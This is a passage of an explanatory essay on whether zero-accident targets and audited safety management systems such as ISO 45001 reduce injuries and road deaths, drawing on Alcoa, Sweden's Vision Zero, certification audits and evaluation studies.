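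ISHN's *Treasury chief gets blunt about safety* (2001) describes a chart that O'Neill, by then US Treasury Secretary, presented at a safety conference. It showed that Alcoa's rate of injuries that made someone miss a day's work fell from 1.86 per 100 workers in 1987 to 0.14 by February 2001, a drop of 92 per cent, or about 17 per cent a year for nearly 14 years.

American workplaces in general were also becoming safer. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (1998) found that a decline in national injury rates in the mid-1990s did not come mainly from states where rates had been high. Over O'Neill's time at Alcoa, the national rate for private industry fell by roughly a quarter. If Alcoa's rate had fallen by the same proportion, it would have ended at about 1.4 instead of 0.14, so the national trend accounts for little of the improvement.

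Alcoa counted its own injuries, so some of the 92 per cent may reflect lighter duties for injured people rather than fewer injuries. But O'Neill took steps that made injuries harder to hide. Soon after he arrived, he had several Carnegie Mellon graduates build a computer system for reporting injuries. EHS Today's *NSC 2013* (2013) reports that he wanted every facility to post its injuries and incidents within 24 hours, with their root causes and the corrective action. In 1996 he dismissed a senior executive who had not passed on news that fumes had made workers ill at a plant in Mexico. A manager at Alcoa could therefore lose more by concealing an incident than by reporting it, which reverses the incentive to conceal that usually undermines a zero target.

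The goal also led managers to change how they made aluminium. To eliminate injuries, they had to understand the manufacturing process and control it tightly, because an unpredictable furnace can both burn workers and ruin metal. MIT Sloan Management Review credits these changes with lowering costs and improving quality as well.

We cannot tell how much of the improvement came from the word "zero", because O'Neill introduced the goal, the reporting system and the tighter process control together, and he had the authority to dismiss people who ignored them. A goal of halving injuries every four years, backed by the same chief executive and computer system, might have done as well. Alcoa is also famous because it succeeded. Chief executives whose zero goals achieved nothing rarely talk about them in public, so the number of such failures is unknown.

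### The Zero Accident Vision companies

In *Success factors for the implementation of a Zero Accident Vision (ZAV)*, Zwetsloot, Kines and colleagues (2015) studied how 27 companies in seven European countries put a commitment to zero accidents into practice. Thirteen were manufacturers, seven construction companies and seven other organisations, including two public agencies. Managers and workers returned 8,819 questionnaires, rating their agreement with 71 statements on a scale from 1 to 4. The researchers also interviewed people at 22 of the companies and held workshops in each country.

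Commitment to the vision scored highest, averaging 3.39 out of 4. "Safety resilience", meaning how well prepared people felt for unexpected events, scored lowest, at 2.86. This is a weakness if a zero vision is meant to prevent major accidents, because they often begin with something nobody planned for.

Twenty of the statements also appeared in a Nordic survey with results from more than 200 companies and sites. Workers at the zero-vision companies gave significantly better answers on all 11 statements about management, which covered whether managers put safety first under production pressure, involved workers in decisions, and treated people fairly after an accident. The zero-vision companies had no consistent advantage on the nine statements about how workers behaved as a group. If the comparison is sound, these companies differ from the others mainly in what their managers do.

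The answers about fair treatment suggest that a company can aim for zero without making people afraid to speak up. However, managers, who decide how to treat injured workers, gave more favourable answers than workers on nearly every subject, and the gap was widest on fairness (3.33 against 3.07).

The study can't show that the vision reduced accidents. Zwetsloot and colleagues acknowledged that they had no control group, no data over time and no reliable accident rates to compare with the survey. Each country's researchers recruited companies that were convenient to reach, and the companies then chose who would answer. Some invited everybody, while others stopped soon after reaching the required minimum of 40 people. The main sponsor, the German statutory accident insurance body, had itself committed to a zero vision. The 8,819 answers came from only 27 companies, all of which had agreed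 to take part.

The study also defined the vision broadly, counting companies that used a similar phrase such as "zero harm" or even "safety first". A company with the motto "safety first" may not have a numerical goal, so its results are weak evidence about the effect of aiming at zero.

The wider argument is similarly vague. Zwetsloot, Leka and Kines (2017), in *Vision Zero*, held that all accidents are preventable and that implementing the vision is a process, not a target. In *Responses to the Vision Zero Articles*, Sherratt and Dainty asked why a company shouldn't then aim to have no accidents and, if it shouldn't, why the name includes "zero". They suggested calling the approach "Innovative Safety" instead. More importantly, they objected that nobody had shown safety to be improving "because of and not in spite of zero".

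Advocates and critics of zero targets disagree about what their best example shows. OSHwiki, the online encyclopaedia of the European Union's workplace safety agency, cites an aluminium smelter that adopted the zero vision and earned a reputation as the world's safest. Sherratt and Dainty examined the published case study of a New Zealand smelter that advocates promote as a zero success, and noted that it credited persistent use of the "hierarchy of control". In this long-established method, a company first tries to remove a hazard, then to separate people from it, and relies on rules and protective clothing only for what is left. The smelter also had a goal of zero, which plausibly kept managers applying the hierarchy after injuries had become uncommon, but one smelter can't establish that.

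The European Commission nevertheless promotes the vision in its workplace safety strategy for 2021 to 2027. Fatal accidents at work in the EU had already fallen by about 70 per cent between 1994 and 2020, according to OSHwiki. Evaluators would need to compare any further fall after 2021 with that earlier trend before crediting the new policy.

### What Sweden changed in 1997

Road deaths make a better test of targets than workplace injuries. Police record nearly all of them, the definition varies little between rich countries, and a whole country has enough of them for trends to be distinguished from chance variation. The authority that builds the roads also has little control over how deaths are counted.

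When Sweden's parliament adopted Vision Zero in 1997, it set a distant goal and changed who was responsible for road deaths. Road safety policy had traditionally concentrated on careless drivers. The new policy still required people to obey traffic rules, but it made those who design and run the road system ultimately responsible for its safety. If drivers predictably break the rules or make mistakes, the designers and operators have to take further steps, such as adding a barrier, lowering the speed limit or building a safer junction, so that nobody dies as a result.

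The designers then needed to know how hard a crash people can survive. Claes Tingvall, a leading figure behind the policy, and Narelle Haworth proposed maximum speeds on this basis in *Vision Zero: An Ethical Approach to Safety and Mobility* (1999). They recommended 30 kilometres an hour where cars might hit pedestrians, 50 where cars might hit each other from the side, and 70 where they might meet head-on. The energy of a moving car rises with the square of its speed:

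energy = ½ × mass × speed²

A car at 50 kilometres an hour has nearly three times the kinetic energy of the same car at 30 (50²/30² ≈ 2.8). A town that wants to keep a limit of 50 can put pedestrians behind a barrier or on a separate path. Otherwise, it should lower the limit.

Head-on collisions killed many people on Sweden's country roads, so Sweden rebuilt wide two-lane roads as "2+1" roads. These have three lanes, with a steel cable barrier between the opposing directions and a middle lane that each direction uses in turn for overtaking. Deaths fell by about three quarters on the converted roads. Drivers hit the cable quite often, but usually damage only the car. A road authority with a target of zero incidents might therefore have judged the barriers a failure, even though a count of deaths and serious injuries would show that they worked.

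Sweden also built roundabouts, made it easier for municipalities to set 30 km/h speed limits, and installed many speed cameras. Cars became safer over the same years. Buyers could compare crash-test results, and electronic stability control, which brakes individual wheels to stop a skid, spread quickly through the Swedish fleet. Cars also became safer in countries without a zero vision, so not all of the later fall in deaths is due to the policy.

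### Sweden's deaths compared with other countries'

OSHwiki calls Sweden's policy a notable success and reports that road deaths have fallen by about half since 2000. How successful the policy looks depends heavily on the starting year and on what happened elsewhere. The table gives rounded official counts.

| | 1997 | 2007 | 2024 | Fall, 1997–2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | 540 | 470 | 210 | 61% |
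| Denmark | 490 | 410 | 145 | 70% |
| Great Britain | 3,600 | 2,950 | 1,600 | 56% |
| United States | 42,000 | 41,000 | 39,000 | 7% |

The first ten years of Sweden's zero vision were disappointing. Sweden recorded 471 road deaths in 2007, against an interim target of no more than 270. Its deaths fell by about 13 per cent over the decade, compared with 18 per cent in Great Britain, which had no zero vision. Rebuilding roads takes a long time, so a slow start does not prove the policy was mistaken, but anyone evaluating it in 2007 would have found little sign that it worked better than the British approach.

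Deaths then fell to 266 by 2010. Stability control and speed cameras were becoming common, but there was also a recession, and recessions tend to reduce road deaths. In 2010 Sweden also stopped counting suicides as road deaths, which removed perhaps 20 cases a year. Denmark had a larger fall over the whole period while mainly using percentage targets for reducing casualties.

Sweden started from a much lower risk than most countries and had fewer easy improvements left. It still had the lowest rate of the four in 2024, at about 2 deaths per 100,000 people, compared with about 2.4 in Denmark and Great Britain and between 11 and 12 in the United States. The comparison supports rebuilding roads and controlling speed. It gives little reason to think that aiming for zero achieves more than aiming for a large percentage reduction, because Denmark and Britain made many of the same changes under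 ordinary targets.

### Whether a numerical target reduces road deaths

In two studies, places with numerical road safety targets improved more than places without them. In *Quantified Road Safety Targets* (1993), the Norwegian road safety researcher Rune Elvik compared Norwegian counties that had numerical targets in their safety plans with counties that had only general aims. Counties with numerical targets, especially ambitious ones, reduced their accident rates more. In *Association Between Setting Quantified Road Safety Targets and Road Fatality Reduction* (2006), S. C. Wong and colleagues studied 14 countries between 1981 and 1999. They compared deaths before and after each country set its target with deaths in countries that had not set one, and found that setting a target was associated with fewer deaths overall.

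This kind of study removes trends the countries share. Suppose deaths fall by 30 per cent in a country after it sets a target, and by 20 per cent over the same years in similar countries without one. The target country has 0.70/0.80 = 0.875 times the deaths it would have had if it had followed the others, so the reduction associated with the target is 12.5 per cent.

The remaining 12.5 per cent could still have other causes. A government usually sets a target when it has already decided to spend money on road safety, and the barriers and breath tests it pays for would save lives without one. This is a selection effect, a difference that exists because more committed governments choose to set targets. A government may also act after an unusually bad year, and deaths would probably fall the next year anyway because the bad year was partly chance. Averaging several years before the target is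 a fairly easy way to reduce this second problem. The selection effect is harder to reduce because nobody assigns targets to countries at random. Elvik's comparison of counties is somewhat more convincing than Wong's comparison of countries, since the counties shared a national government, traffic laws and much the same cars, but they too chose their own targets.

Britain is a rare case of a government giving up a target. In 2000 it set a goal of reducing road deaths and serious injuries by 40 per cent by 2010, and it met the goal comfortably, with deaths down to 1,850. In 2011 ministers published a road safety strategy without a national target, and by 2019 deaths had fallen only a further 5 per cent, to about 1,750. This slowdown is what would be expected if the target had kept up pressure to reduce deaths, and it fits Elvik's and Wong's findings. But it adds little independent support,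 because most of the earlier fall came after 2007, during the recession, and after 2010 the government also cut spending on local councils and the police.

### Cities that adopted the vision without rebuilding their streets

Many American cities have adopted Vision Zero since 2014, but some took up the slogan without much of the engineering. In 2015 Los Angeles committed to ending traffic deaths by 2025. Fewer than 200 people a year were dying on its streets at the time. More than 300 died in 2023, an increase of more than half, while deaths across the United States rose by about 15 per cent over the same period. Campaigners calculated that the city had built only about 5 per cent of the bus lanes, cycle lanes and other improvements in its 2015 street plan. In 2024 voters passed a measure that requires the city to install these improvements when it resurfaces a street.

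Helsinki had no traffic deaths in the year ending July 2025. More than half of its streets have a limit of 30 kilometres an hour, and the city has spent decades narrowing roads and adding cameras and crossings. Because it had been averaging only a handful of deaths a year, reaching zero took some luck and another year may well be worse, but the low average itself owes far less to luck.

The two cities differ in size, public transport and much else, and people in Los Angeles drive far more, so comparing them cannot show how large the effect of street design is. But the evidence from the converted Swedish roads does not depend on comparing cities, and it supports the same conclusion. A target can save lives if it leads to barriers or lower speeds, but probably won't if it leads to posters.

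### Why some targets led to improvement

Alcoa gave responsibility to plant managers who could alter the furnaces, and O'Neill could dismiss a manager who did nothing. Sweden gave responsibility to officials who could alter the roads. Los Angeles and Laing O'Rourke lacked this arrangement. In Los Angeles the mayor announced the goal, but building a bus lane or narrowing a road needed money and the agreement of council members whose constituents wanted to drive and park. Laing O'Rourke had a programme called Mission Zero but still failed to deal with workers doing jobs they had not trained for.

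The Swedish and Danish results are more trustworthy than any company's injury rate, including Alcoa's, because a road authority can't hide deaths. That also makes road targets poor evidence of how targets work at companies that count their own accidents.

After Sweden missed its target in 2007, it set a difficult but possible target of at most 220 deaths in 2020 and kept zero as the long-term aim. The road authority also began to publish yearly figures on conditions that affect deaths, such as the share of traffic within the speed limit, the share of people wearing seat belts, and the share of fast-road traffic on roads with a central barrier. These figures respond to the authority's actions much sooner than deaths do, and chance affects them much less.

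In 2020 Sweden recorded 204 road deaths and met the target, partly because of the pandemic. However, only about half of the traffic on national roads kept to the speed limit, against a target of 80 per cent. The death count alone would have suggested that the work was on schedule, but the speed figures showed that a large and well-understood hazard remained and that the authority had not yet found a way to control it.

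## How an audited safety management system works

Sweden's road authority learned more from measuring traffic speeds than from counting deaths, because the speeds showed which control was failing. A safety management system similarly measures the controls on every serious hazard in an organisation.

The best-known standard for such a system is ISO's *Occupational health and safety management systems* (2018), usually called ISO 45001. ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, is a federation of national standards bodies. ISO 45001 follows a plan-do-check-act cycle, in which a company plans its controls, puts them into effect, checks the results, corrects what went wrong and starts again. ISO uses the same cycle in its standards for quality, the environment and, since 2023, artificial intelligence (ISO/IEC 42001).

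### One pressure vessel through the cycle

Suppose a chemical plant with 200 workers has a steel reactor in which operators heat a mixture at ten times atmospheric pressure. If the pressure rises too far, a relief valve should open and let some of the contents escape to a safe place. If the valve fails, the reactor may burst.

The plant's engineers and operators begin by listing how that could happen. The standard requires them to consider non-routine work such as cleaning and start-up, past incidents at other organisations, and people nearby who don't work at the plant. Their list includes corrosion, a blocked relief valve, and an operator who adds the ingredients in the wrong order.

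The company then assesses the risk of each hazard, allowing for the controls already in place. ISO requires a written method but lets the company choose it. Many companies score likelihood and severity from 1 to 5 and multiply the two. A burst reactor might score 1 × 5 = 5 and slips on a wet floor 4 × 2 = 8, so the plant would deal with the floor first. A company can therefore follow its own method and still give its most severe hazard a low priority.

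The standard requires the plant to choose its controls using the hierarchy of control, as the New Zealand smelter did. If possible, the plant should switch to a process that needs no pressure. If it can't, it should use a less dangerous ingredient, then engineering such as an automatic cut-off for the heating, then procedures and training. Protective equipment comes last, and would do little against an exploding reactor. Suppose the plant cannot avoid the pressure, so it installs the cut-off and decides to test the relief valve every year. It makes the maintenance manager responsible for the tests, but its top managers remain accountable for the whole system.

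In the third year the valve sticks during its test. Nobody is hurt, so the injury rate doesn't change. The plant replaces the valve the same day and investigates the cause, with operators taking part, as the standard requires. The investigators find that residue has clogged the valve because the purchasing department switched to a cheaper ingredient eight months earlier. The plant should have assessed that change before making it, but nobody in purchasing knew that a new ingredient could affect a valve.

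If the plant only replaced the valve, the new one would clog too. So it also checks the valves on its other vessels, starts testing valves every six months, and requires an engineer's signature before anyone buys a new ingredient. Some months later, it must check whether these measures have worked. Top managers review the whole system at planned intervals, including incidents, audit results and resources. At the next review, they might learn that the maintenance team is too small to test valves twice as often, and would have to decide whether to hire someone.

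Each step leaves a record:

| Step | Record at the plant |
|---|---|
| Identification | Entry for the reactor in a list of hazards |
| Risk assessment | The scoring method, the score and the reasons for it |
| Control | Drawings, operating procedure, test schedule |
| Named owner | Document that makes the maintenance manager responsible, with proof of training |
| Monitoring | Dated valve tests, and proof that the test gauge was accurate |
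| Incident investigation | Report on the stuck valve and its causes |
| Management review | Minutes, with decisions on staff and money |
| Correction | List of actions with dates, and the result of the later check |

With these records, someone who arrives two years later can trace the stuck valve from the failed test to the new rule about signatures. But keeping them takes time. *Characteristics of successful safety programmes*, a chapter of a New Zealand textbook, lists arguments against such systems, including that they can direct resources to maintaining the system instead of solving problems. For example, a maintenance manager might spend an afternoon updating the test schedule rather than testing valves.

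### A target inside the system

A company that runs a safety management system under ISO 45001 must also set objectives and make them measurable if practicable. For each objective, it must decide what it will do, what resources it will need, who is responsible, when the work will be finished and how it will judge the result. A zero-harm target can be one of these objectives, but it then needs a plan and a budget. Many companies and cities had targets that lacked these.

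The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency that sets standards for international flight, separates the parts of a target more clearly. Its *Amendment 2 to Annex 19* (2026) defines a safety objective as a desired outcome, an indicator as a measure of progress towards it, and a target as the indicator's intended value over a given period. The chemical plant's objective might be that no vessel ever bursts. Its indicator could be the share of relief valves tested on time, with a target of 100 per cent this year. If the plant reaches only 80 per cent, it knows which valves it missed and can test them next week, but it learns almost nothing from a year without a burst vessel.

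ISO also requires companies to remove, where they can, obstacles to workers' participation, such as reprisals and policies that penalise it. A crew bonus that depends on recording no injuries is arguably such a policy, because workers lose money if they report an injury. An auditor could raise this, so the system offers some protection against the under-reporting that zero-harm targets can cause.

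ISO 45001 sets no level of safety that a company must reach, so an unambitious firm could choose objectives such as finishing its training courses by December. A public promise of zero harm at least commits the firm to an outcome that matters to the people at risk.

### The main forms

ISO 45001 replaced OHSAS 18001, which Britain's national standards body published in 1999. According to Eastern Research Group's *Occupational Health and Safety Management Systems* (2021), a study for the US Department of Labor, more than 93,000 organisations had adopted OHSAS 18001 or something similar by 2011. Companies certified to OHSAS 18001 had until September 2021 to move to ISO 45001, which ISO reviewed in 2024 and left in force.

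The table compares ISO 45001 with three systems that the law makes compulsory.

| System | Main concern | Who must have it | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 45001 | Injuries and ill health at work | Nobody, unless a customer or regulator insists | A certifier, if the company hires one |
| ICAO Annex 19 | Aviation accidents | Airlines, airports and others, through national law | The national aviation authority |
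| ISM Code | Safety and pollution at sea | Operators of most large ships on international voyages | The country of registration, or a body acting for it |
| US process safety management | Releases of dangerous chemicals | Plants above set quantities | The company itself every three years, and OSHA if it inspects |

Aviation safety management systems have four components. In Australia, according to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB), these are policy, objectives and planning; risk management; assurance, which means checking that controls work; and training and promotion. An airline that found aircraft straying onto an active runway at one airport would assess and control that hazard under risk management, and monitor later cases under assurance. From 26 November 2026, the rules will also cover certified heliports and companies that fly remotely piloted aircraft internationally,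 according to ICAO's *Adoption of Amendment 2 to Annex 19* (2025).

The International Safety Management (ISM) Code became compulsory for the first types of ship in 1998. It requires one certificate for the company and one for each ship, because a company with a good head office can still have a badly run ship. The company must also appoint someone on shore with direct access to its most senior managers, so that a captain's warning about a faulty bow door, for example, can reach them without relying on middle managers to pass it on.

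The American rule on process safety management has 14 elements and is more specific about equipment. Its "mechanical integrity" element requires plants to inspect and test pressure vessels and relief valves, and to correct faults before further use or in a safe and timely manner. The rule does not require plants to set objectives. It requires an audit every three years, but the audit need not involve an outsider.

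These systems resemble each other more because regulators copied existing practice than because evidence showed that it worked. According to the ATSB, when companies asked what they had to do to comply, regulators gathered activities that looked like best practice. The ATSB also notes that the structure has stayed much the same for workplace injuries and rare transport disasters, although preventing them requires very different things. Researchers have studied certified and regulated firms to try to find out whether these systems reduce accidents.

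### How an audit proceeds

A company can audit itself, and ISO 45001 requires it to do so at planned intervals with objective, impartial auditors. A customer can also audit a supplier, as when an oil company checks a drilling contractor before hiring it. But a supplier with fifty customers may face fifty audits. A third-party audit results in one certificate that all the customers can accept. BS 5750, the British standard from which these schemes descend, appeared in 1979 to spare suppliers to the Ministry of Defence from burdensome quality inspections.

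A company may also declare that it conforms to ISO 45001 without anyone else checking. A claim to "follow" or "conform to" the standard is therefore much weaker than a certificate, although it sounds similar.

Eastern Research Group describes how a third-party audit works. The company hires a certifier, and the two agree which sites and activities the audit will cover. Auditors first read the documents and check that the company is carrying out its own audits and management reviews. They then visit the site to inspect the work, read records and interview people. The certifiers' rules say they must interview the managers legally responsible for safety, workers' safety representatives, people who monitor employees' health, and permanent and temporary staff. The rules only recommend interviewing contractors' managers and workers. This is a serious gap for high-hazard plants, where contractors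 often do dangerous maintenance, and all 15 people who died at Texas City were contract workers.

The number of auditor-days depends on the size of the workforce and the level of risk. For the first certification of a chemical plant with 200 workers, the guideline is 13 days, divided among the audit team. A high-risk company with 50 workers gets 8 days, and one with 5,000 gets 28. Auditors see a much smaller share of what the larger company does, since it has 100 times as many workers but only 3.5 times as many auditor-days.

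Auditors record each failure to meet a requirement as a nonconformity. Under ISO/IEC 17021, the international rules for certifiers, a nonconformity is major if it affects the system's ability to achieve its intended results, and otherwise minor. One late valve test would probably be minor, but a plant that had stopped testing valves would have a major nonconformity. The certifier must verify that the company has corrected any major nonconformity before it issues a certificate. If it cannot verify the correction within six months of the site audit, it must repeat that audit. For a minor nonconformity, the company needs only a satisfactory plan to correct it. People who took no part in the audit then decide whether to certify the company.

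The auditors return for a shorter surveillance audit each year and a full one in the third year. Between visits, a certified company must tell the certifier without delay about any serious incident or legal breach that involves the regulator. The certifier may then carry out a special audit, and can suspend or withdraw the certificate.

### What auditors can learn from a sample

A plant may have thousands of valve tests, work permits and training records, and auditors have time to read only some of them. If a fraction *p* of the records are faulty and an auditor picks 20 at random, the chance of finding at least one fault is:

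chance of finding a fault = 1 − (1 − *p*)^20

If 5 per cent of records are faulty, an auditor who samples 20 has about a 64 per cent chance of finding at least one faulty record (1 − 0.95^20). If 1 per cent are faulty, the chance is only 18 per cent, and the auditor would need to sample about 300 records to raise it to 95 per cent. If auditors take a fresh sample of 20 in each of three years and the fault rate stays at 1 per cent, the chance of finding at least one rises from 18 to about 45 per cent (1 − 0.99^60).

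Sampling is thus good at detecting widespread neglect but poor at finding a single dangerous exception. If one of 1,000 valves is overdue for testing, a random sample of 20 has a 2 per cent chance of including it. A competent auditor improves on these odds by checking the riskiest areas first. At the chemical plant, she would ask for the reactor's records before the canteen's. When she finds a fault, she can also ask why the plant's own checks missed it, and the answer may reveal a weakness that affects hundreds of other records.

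The formula also assumes that the auditor recognises a faulty record. If a technician signed for a valve test that never took place, the record still looks correct. The auditor might discover this by asking the technician to demonstrate the test, or by noticing that he signed for six valves at opposite ends of the site within ten minutes.

### What a certificate covers

An ISO 45001 certificate covers a company's safety management system for specific sites and activities. It lists those sites and activities, the company's name and location, the certificate's start and expiry dates, and an identification code. It does not include the company's injury rate or the number of nonconformities. Certifiers must keep what they learn about a client confidential, so someone who lives next to a certified plant can usually find out whether the certificate is valid but not what the auditors found.

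A company may limit the scope of its certification to part of its operations. ISO warns companies not to use the scope to leave out activities that affect safety, or to mislead people, but a customer should still check that the certificate covers the plant that makes the product and not only the head office. ISO 45001 also does not cover product safety, so a certified factory could protect its own workers well while making defective relief valves for other factories.

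Eastern Research Group explains that auditors examine how a company tracks its legal duties and corrects breaches, but do not certify that it obeys the law. Under the rules of the main American accreditor, a certifier that finds breaches may still issue the certificate if it is satisfied that the system is dealing with them and that together they do not amount to a major nonconformity, but deliberate or persistent breaches rule out certification.

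Eastern Research Group concludes that a certificate from an accredited body gives confidence that a company has achieved "a high degree of performance" in managing health and safety. This is true only if "performance" means how well the company runs its system. ISO warns that adopting its standard "will not in itself guarantee prevention of work-related injury and ill health".

### Who checks the certifier

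Anyone can set up a business that issues certificates, so customers need a way to tell careful certifiers from careless ones. An accreditation body examines a certifier's offices, records and auditors, and sends observers to some of its audits. It accredits certifiers only for particular groups of industries, since an auditor who knows restaurants may not recognise a badly maintained reactor. A certifier may not advise a company on its safety system and then certify it. However, companies still choose and pay their certifiers, which creates a conflict of interest.

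Most countries have a single accreditation body, often a government agency. The United States has private ones, of which the ANSI National Accreditation Board (ANAB) is the most active in accrediting American certifiers. Accreditation bodies review one another and agree to recognise one another's work, so a certificate from Japan is acceptable in Brazil. The International Accreditation Forum ran this arrangement until a new body, Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated, took it over on 1 January 2026, according to ANAB's *Global Accreditation Cooperation*.

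So a neighbour of the chemical plant relies on a certifier, the accreditor that checks the certifier, and the other accreditors that check that accreditor. Each layer makes gross incompetence less likely. But normally only the certifier's auditors examine the plant, and the layers above them mainly check whether the auditors followed the right procedure.

### System audits, product tests and safety cases

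An audit of the management system finds different problems from an inspection of the equipment, though people often mistake it for one. A technical test of the reactor might involve filling it with water and raising the pressure well above the normal level, or measuring its wall thickness with ultrasound. Such a test can find a cracked weld that no auditor would see in the records. From the schedule and a few interviews, an auditor could learn something the test would miss, such as that the plant has cut its maintenance staff and will probably miss the next three inspections.

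A plant can pass both the technical test and the audit and still be unsafe. Suppose the reactor is sound, and the relief valve opens at the right pressure and has been tested on time every year, but the valve is too small to release gas as fast as a runaway reaction would produce it. The test confirms that the valve works as designed, and the audit confirms that people maintain it as planned, but neither shows that the design is wrong. *Characteristics of successful safety programmes* reports a related criticism, that conventional audits check for predefined policies and barriers instead of assessing whether the system's design and assumptions are adequate.

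A safety case is more likely to expose this kind of fault. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. The plant would have to claim that the reactor will not burst under any foreseeable condition, and support this by showing that the wall can withstand the working pressure, that the valve can release gas as fast as the worst reaction produces it, and that staff will keep the valve in working order. Calculating the required release rate would show that the valve is too small. Evidence for the other two claims would come from technical tests and the management system's records, so a safety case depends on both.

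Operators of offshore oil platforms in British waters have had to submit safety cases to a regulator since the inquiry into the Piper Alpha fire. The regulator can challenge the reasoning about a specific platform, which an ISO 45001 auditor has no duty to do. But a safety case goes out of date when the system it describes changes. At the chemical plant, the cheaper ingredient would have undermined a safety case's argument about the valve on the day it was first delivered, and only a working management system would have alerted anyone.

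The main weakness of a safety case is that the organisation that wants approval usually writes it, and may collect evidence for a conclusion it has already reached. In 2006 a Nimrod, a British military aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died. The manufacturer had begun the aircraft's safety case, and the Ministry of Defence had completed it in 2005. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the safety case had missed serious fire hazards that a careful one would have identified. The people who prepared it had assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had been flying for more than thirty years.

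## Whether certified or compulsory management systems reduce accidents

A safety management system, like the Nimrod's safety case, can look thorough on paper and prevent nothing. To find out whether certified systems prevent accidents, researchers compare the records of workplaces with and without them. The comparison is difficult because companies that seek a certificate may already be safer, or more worried, than companies that don't.

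### Certified workplaces in the United States

Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024), in *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?*, dealt with this problem better than most. They used records from some of the world's largest certifiers to identify American workplaces certified to OHSAS 18001, the forerunner of ISO 45001, and linked these to Bureau of Labor Statistics injury data for individual workplaces from 1995 to 2016. Workplaces that sought certification already had fewer injuries and illnesses than comparable ones. They estimated that certification then reduced cases by a further 20 per cent, and reduced cases in which the injured person moved to another job or to restricted duties by 24 per cent.

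To separate the effect of certification from the earlier advantage, they first estimated how likely each workplace was to seek a certificate, given its characteristics. They matched certified workplaces with uncertified ones that had been about equally likely to seek one. Then they compared how much injuries changed in the two groups, a method called difference-in-differences, much as Wong and colleagues had done for countries with and without road safety targets.

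Suppose a certified site's injury rate falls from 4 per 100 workers to 2.56, while the rate at a matched uncertified site falls from 5 to 4. The certified site's rate is now 64 per cent of its earlier level and the uncertified site's is 80 per cent, so the estimated effect of certification is a 20 per cent reduction (0.64/0.80 = 0.80). Comparing only the later rates would give a 36 per cent reduction (2.56/4 = 0.64), which overstates the effect because the certified site was safer to begin with.

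As with the road targets, the estimate can still include the effects of other changes that happened at the same time. For example, a new plant manager who cares about safety might apply for a certificate and also replace the old presses.

Certification may also change how injuries are reported. A certified site has to record and investigate incidents, so it may report injuries it used to miss, which would make the system look less effective than it is. Or its managers may discourage reports because customers now look at the figures. The 24 per cent result rules out the possibility that certified sites merely moved injured people to lighter duties to avoid recording time off, since cases with restricted duties would then have risen. But workers may still have left more injuries unreported.

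Certifiers now use the study in their marketing, as in Bureau Veritas' *Harvard study shows health safety management systems make safer workplace*. They had a commercial interest in the result but little opportunity to influence it, because they supplied the certification records and not the injury figures.

Lo, Pagell and colleagues (2014), in *OHSAS 18001 Certification and Operating Performance*, had earlier found an improvement, measured in breaches of safety rules per 10,000 employees rather than injuries. They searched websites, annual reports and news for all 8,477 manufacturers listed on American stock exchanges, and found 374 with a certificate, of which 211 had enough data. They compared each certified company with an average of about 28 others of similar size and profitability in the same industry. The certified companies improved significantly more than the others over the two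 years up to certification, but not in the year before that.

The certified companies also gained in sales, productivity and profitability. Lo and colleagues argued that a purely ceremonial certificate might attract customers but would not change how a factory works, so the gain in productivity suggested that the factories' operations had really changed. But better management in general could have led to both the certificate and the gain in productivity.

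Breaches of rules are a poor measure of safety. Two years before certification, these companies averaged 0.089 breaches per 10,000 employees a year, so a company with 10,000 employees would have one about every 11 years. Inspectors find breaches only where they inspect, and a company might have certified one factory while the count covered all of them. Viswanathan and colleagues measured injuries at individual workplaces, so their results are more convincing.

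### Why other studies found less

*Effectiveness of OHSAS 18001 in reducing accidents at work* (Dyreborg, Vester Thorsen and colleagues, 2024) found no effect of certification on accidents in Denmark. The study compared 805 workplaces that adopted a certified system between 2010 and 2018 with 12,297 matched workplaces that didn't. The adopters' risk of severe accidents was already 14 per cent lower than at the other workplaces two years before certification, and it was 15 per cent lower three years after. Reportable accidents as a whole didn't fall relative to the other workplaces either.

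Dyreborg and colleagues offered two explanations for the early gap. Safer workplaces may choose to become certified, or workplaces may improve while they prepare for the first audit. If the second explanation is right, the system works, but the benefit comes before certification. According to Lo and colleagues, preparation usually takes 6 to 18 months. A gap that existed two years before certification is therefore more likely to be there because safer workplaces chose to apply.

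The Danish result is a weaker contradiction than it looks because its estimates have wide margins of error. The relative risk of severe accidents fell from 0.86 to 0.85, or about 1 per cent. If the two margins are independent, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the change runs from roughly 18 per cent fewer severe accidents to 18 per cent more. The study is therefore good evidence against a very large effect, but it can't rule out a 10 per cent reduction.

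Uncertified workplaces also differ between countries. European Union law requires every employer to assess the risks to its workers, so an uncertified Danish factory already has to do part of what the standard requires. American federal law has no general requirement to assess risks. A certificate may therefore add less in Denmark than in the United States, even if the management system works equally well in both countries.

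In Spain the selection effect may be reversed. *Organisational benefits of having a certified occupational health safety management system*, a certification body's podcast, describes two Spanish studies in which companies that sought a certificate had worse incident rates than those that didn't. If a company applies after a run of bad years, a simple before-and-after comparison will overstate the certificate's effect, because some improvement would have come anyway. The same problem arises when governments set road targets after a bad year. According to the podcast, many earlier studies also covered few companies and had only company-wide data when just part of a company was certified.

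Lafuente and Abad (2018), in *Analysis of the relationship between the adoption of the OHSAS 18001 and business performance*, found an effect of adopting OHSAS 18001 in Spanish manufacturing firms but not in construction firms. One plausible reason is that a factory repeats the same tasks for years, so its written procedures stay useful, whereas a building site changes every week.

A comparison of six companies in Iran found no clear effect of certification, but it was too small to have had much chance of finding one. If three of six companies were certified and certification made no difference, all three would still have fewer accidents than the other three one time in 20. A less complete separation would be even more likely to occur by chance.

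Evidence on ISO 45001 itself is thinner. *The consequences of ISO 45001* (Joo and Baek, 2023) used a 2021 South Korean survey to compare certified workplaces with matched uncertified ones. The certified workplaces had internal arrangements more favourable to safety, but injuries and deaths did not differ significantly. A single survey can't show whether the certified workplaces had been less safe before certification. Joo and Baek also noted that the standard was still new and that certification doesn't require a company to achieve any particular safety result.

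*Effectiveness of Occupational Safety and Health interventions*, a review of research on these systems, cites 12 works for a positive effect and 10 for a neutral one. These counts give a study of six companies as much weight as a study of thousands, so readers can infer little from them about the size of the effect.

Even when certified companies do well on average, some may do very little. *Differences in occupational health and safety efforts* compared certified and uncertified workplaces in Denmark and found that the certified ones generally did more, both in running the system and in dealing with specific hazards. But a small group of certified workplaces did considerably less than the uncertified ones, and a customer can't identify them from the certificate alone.

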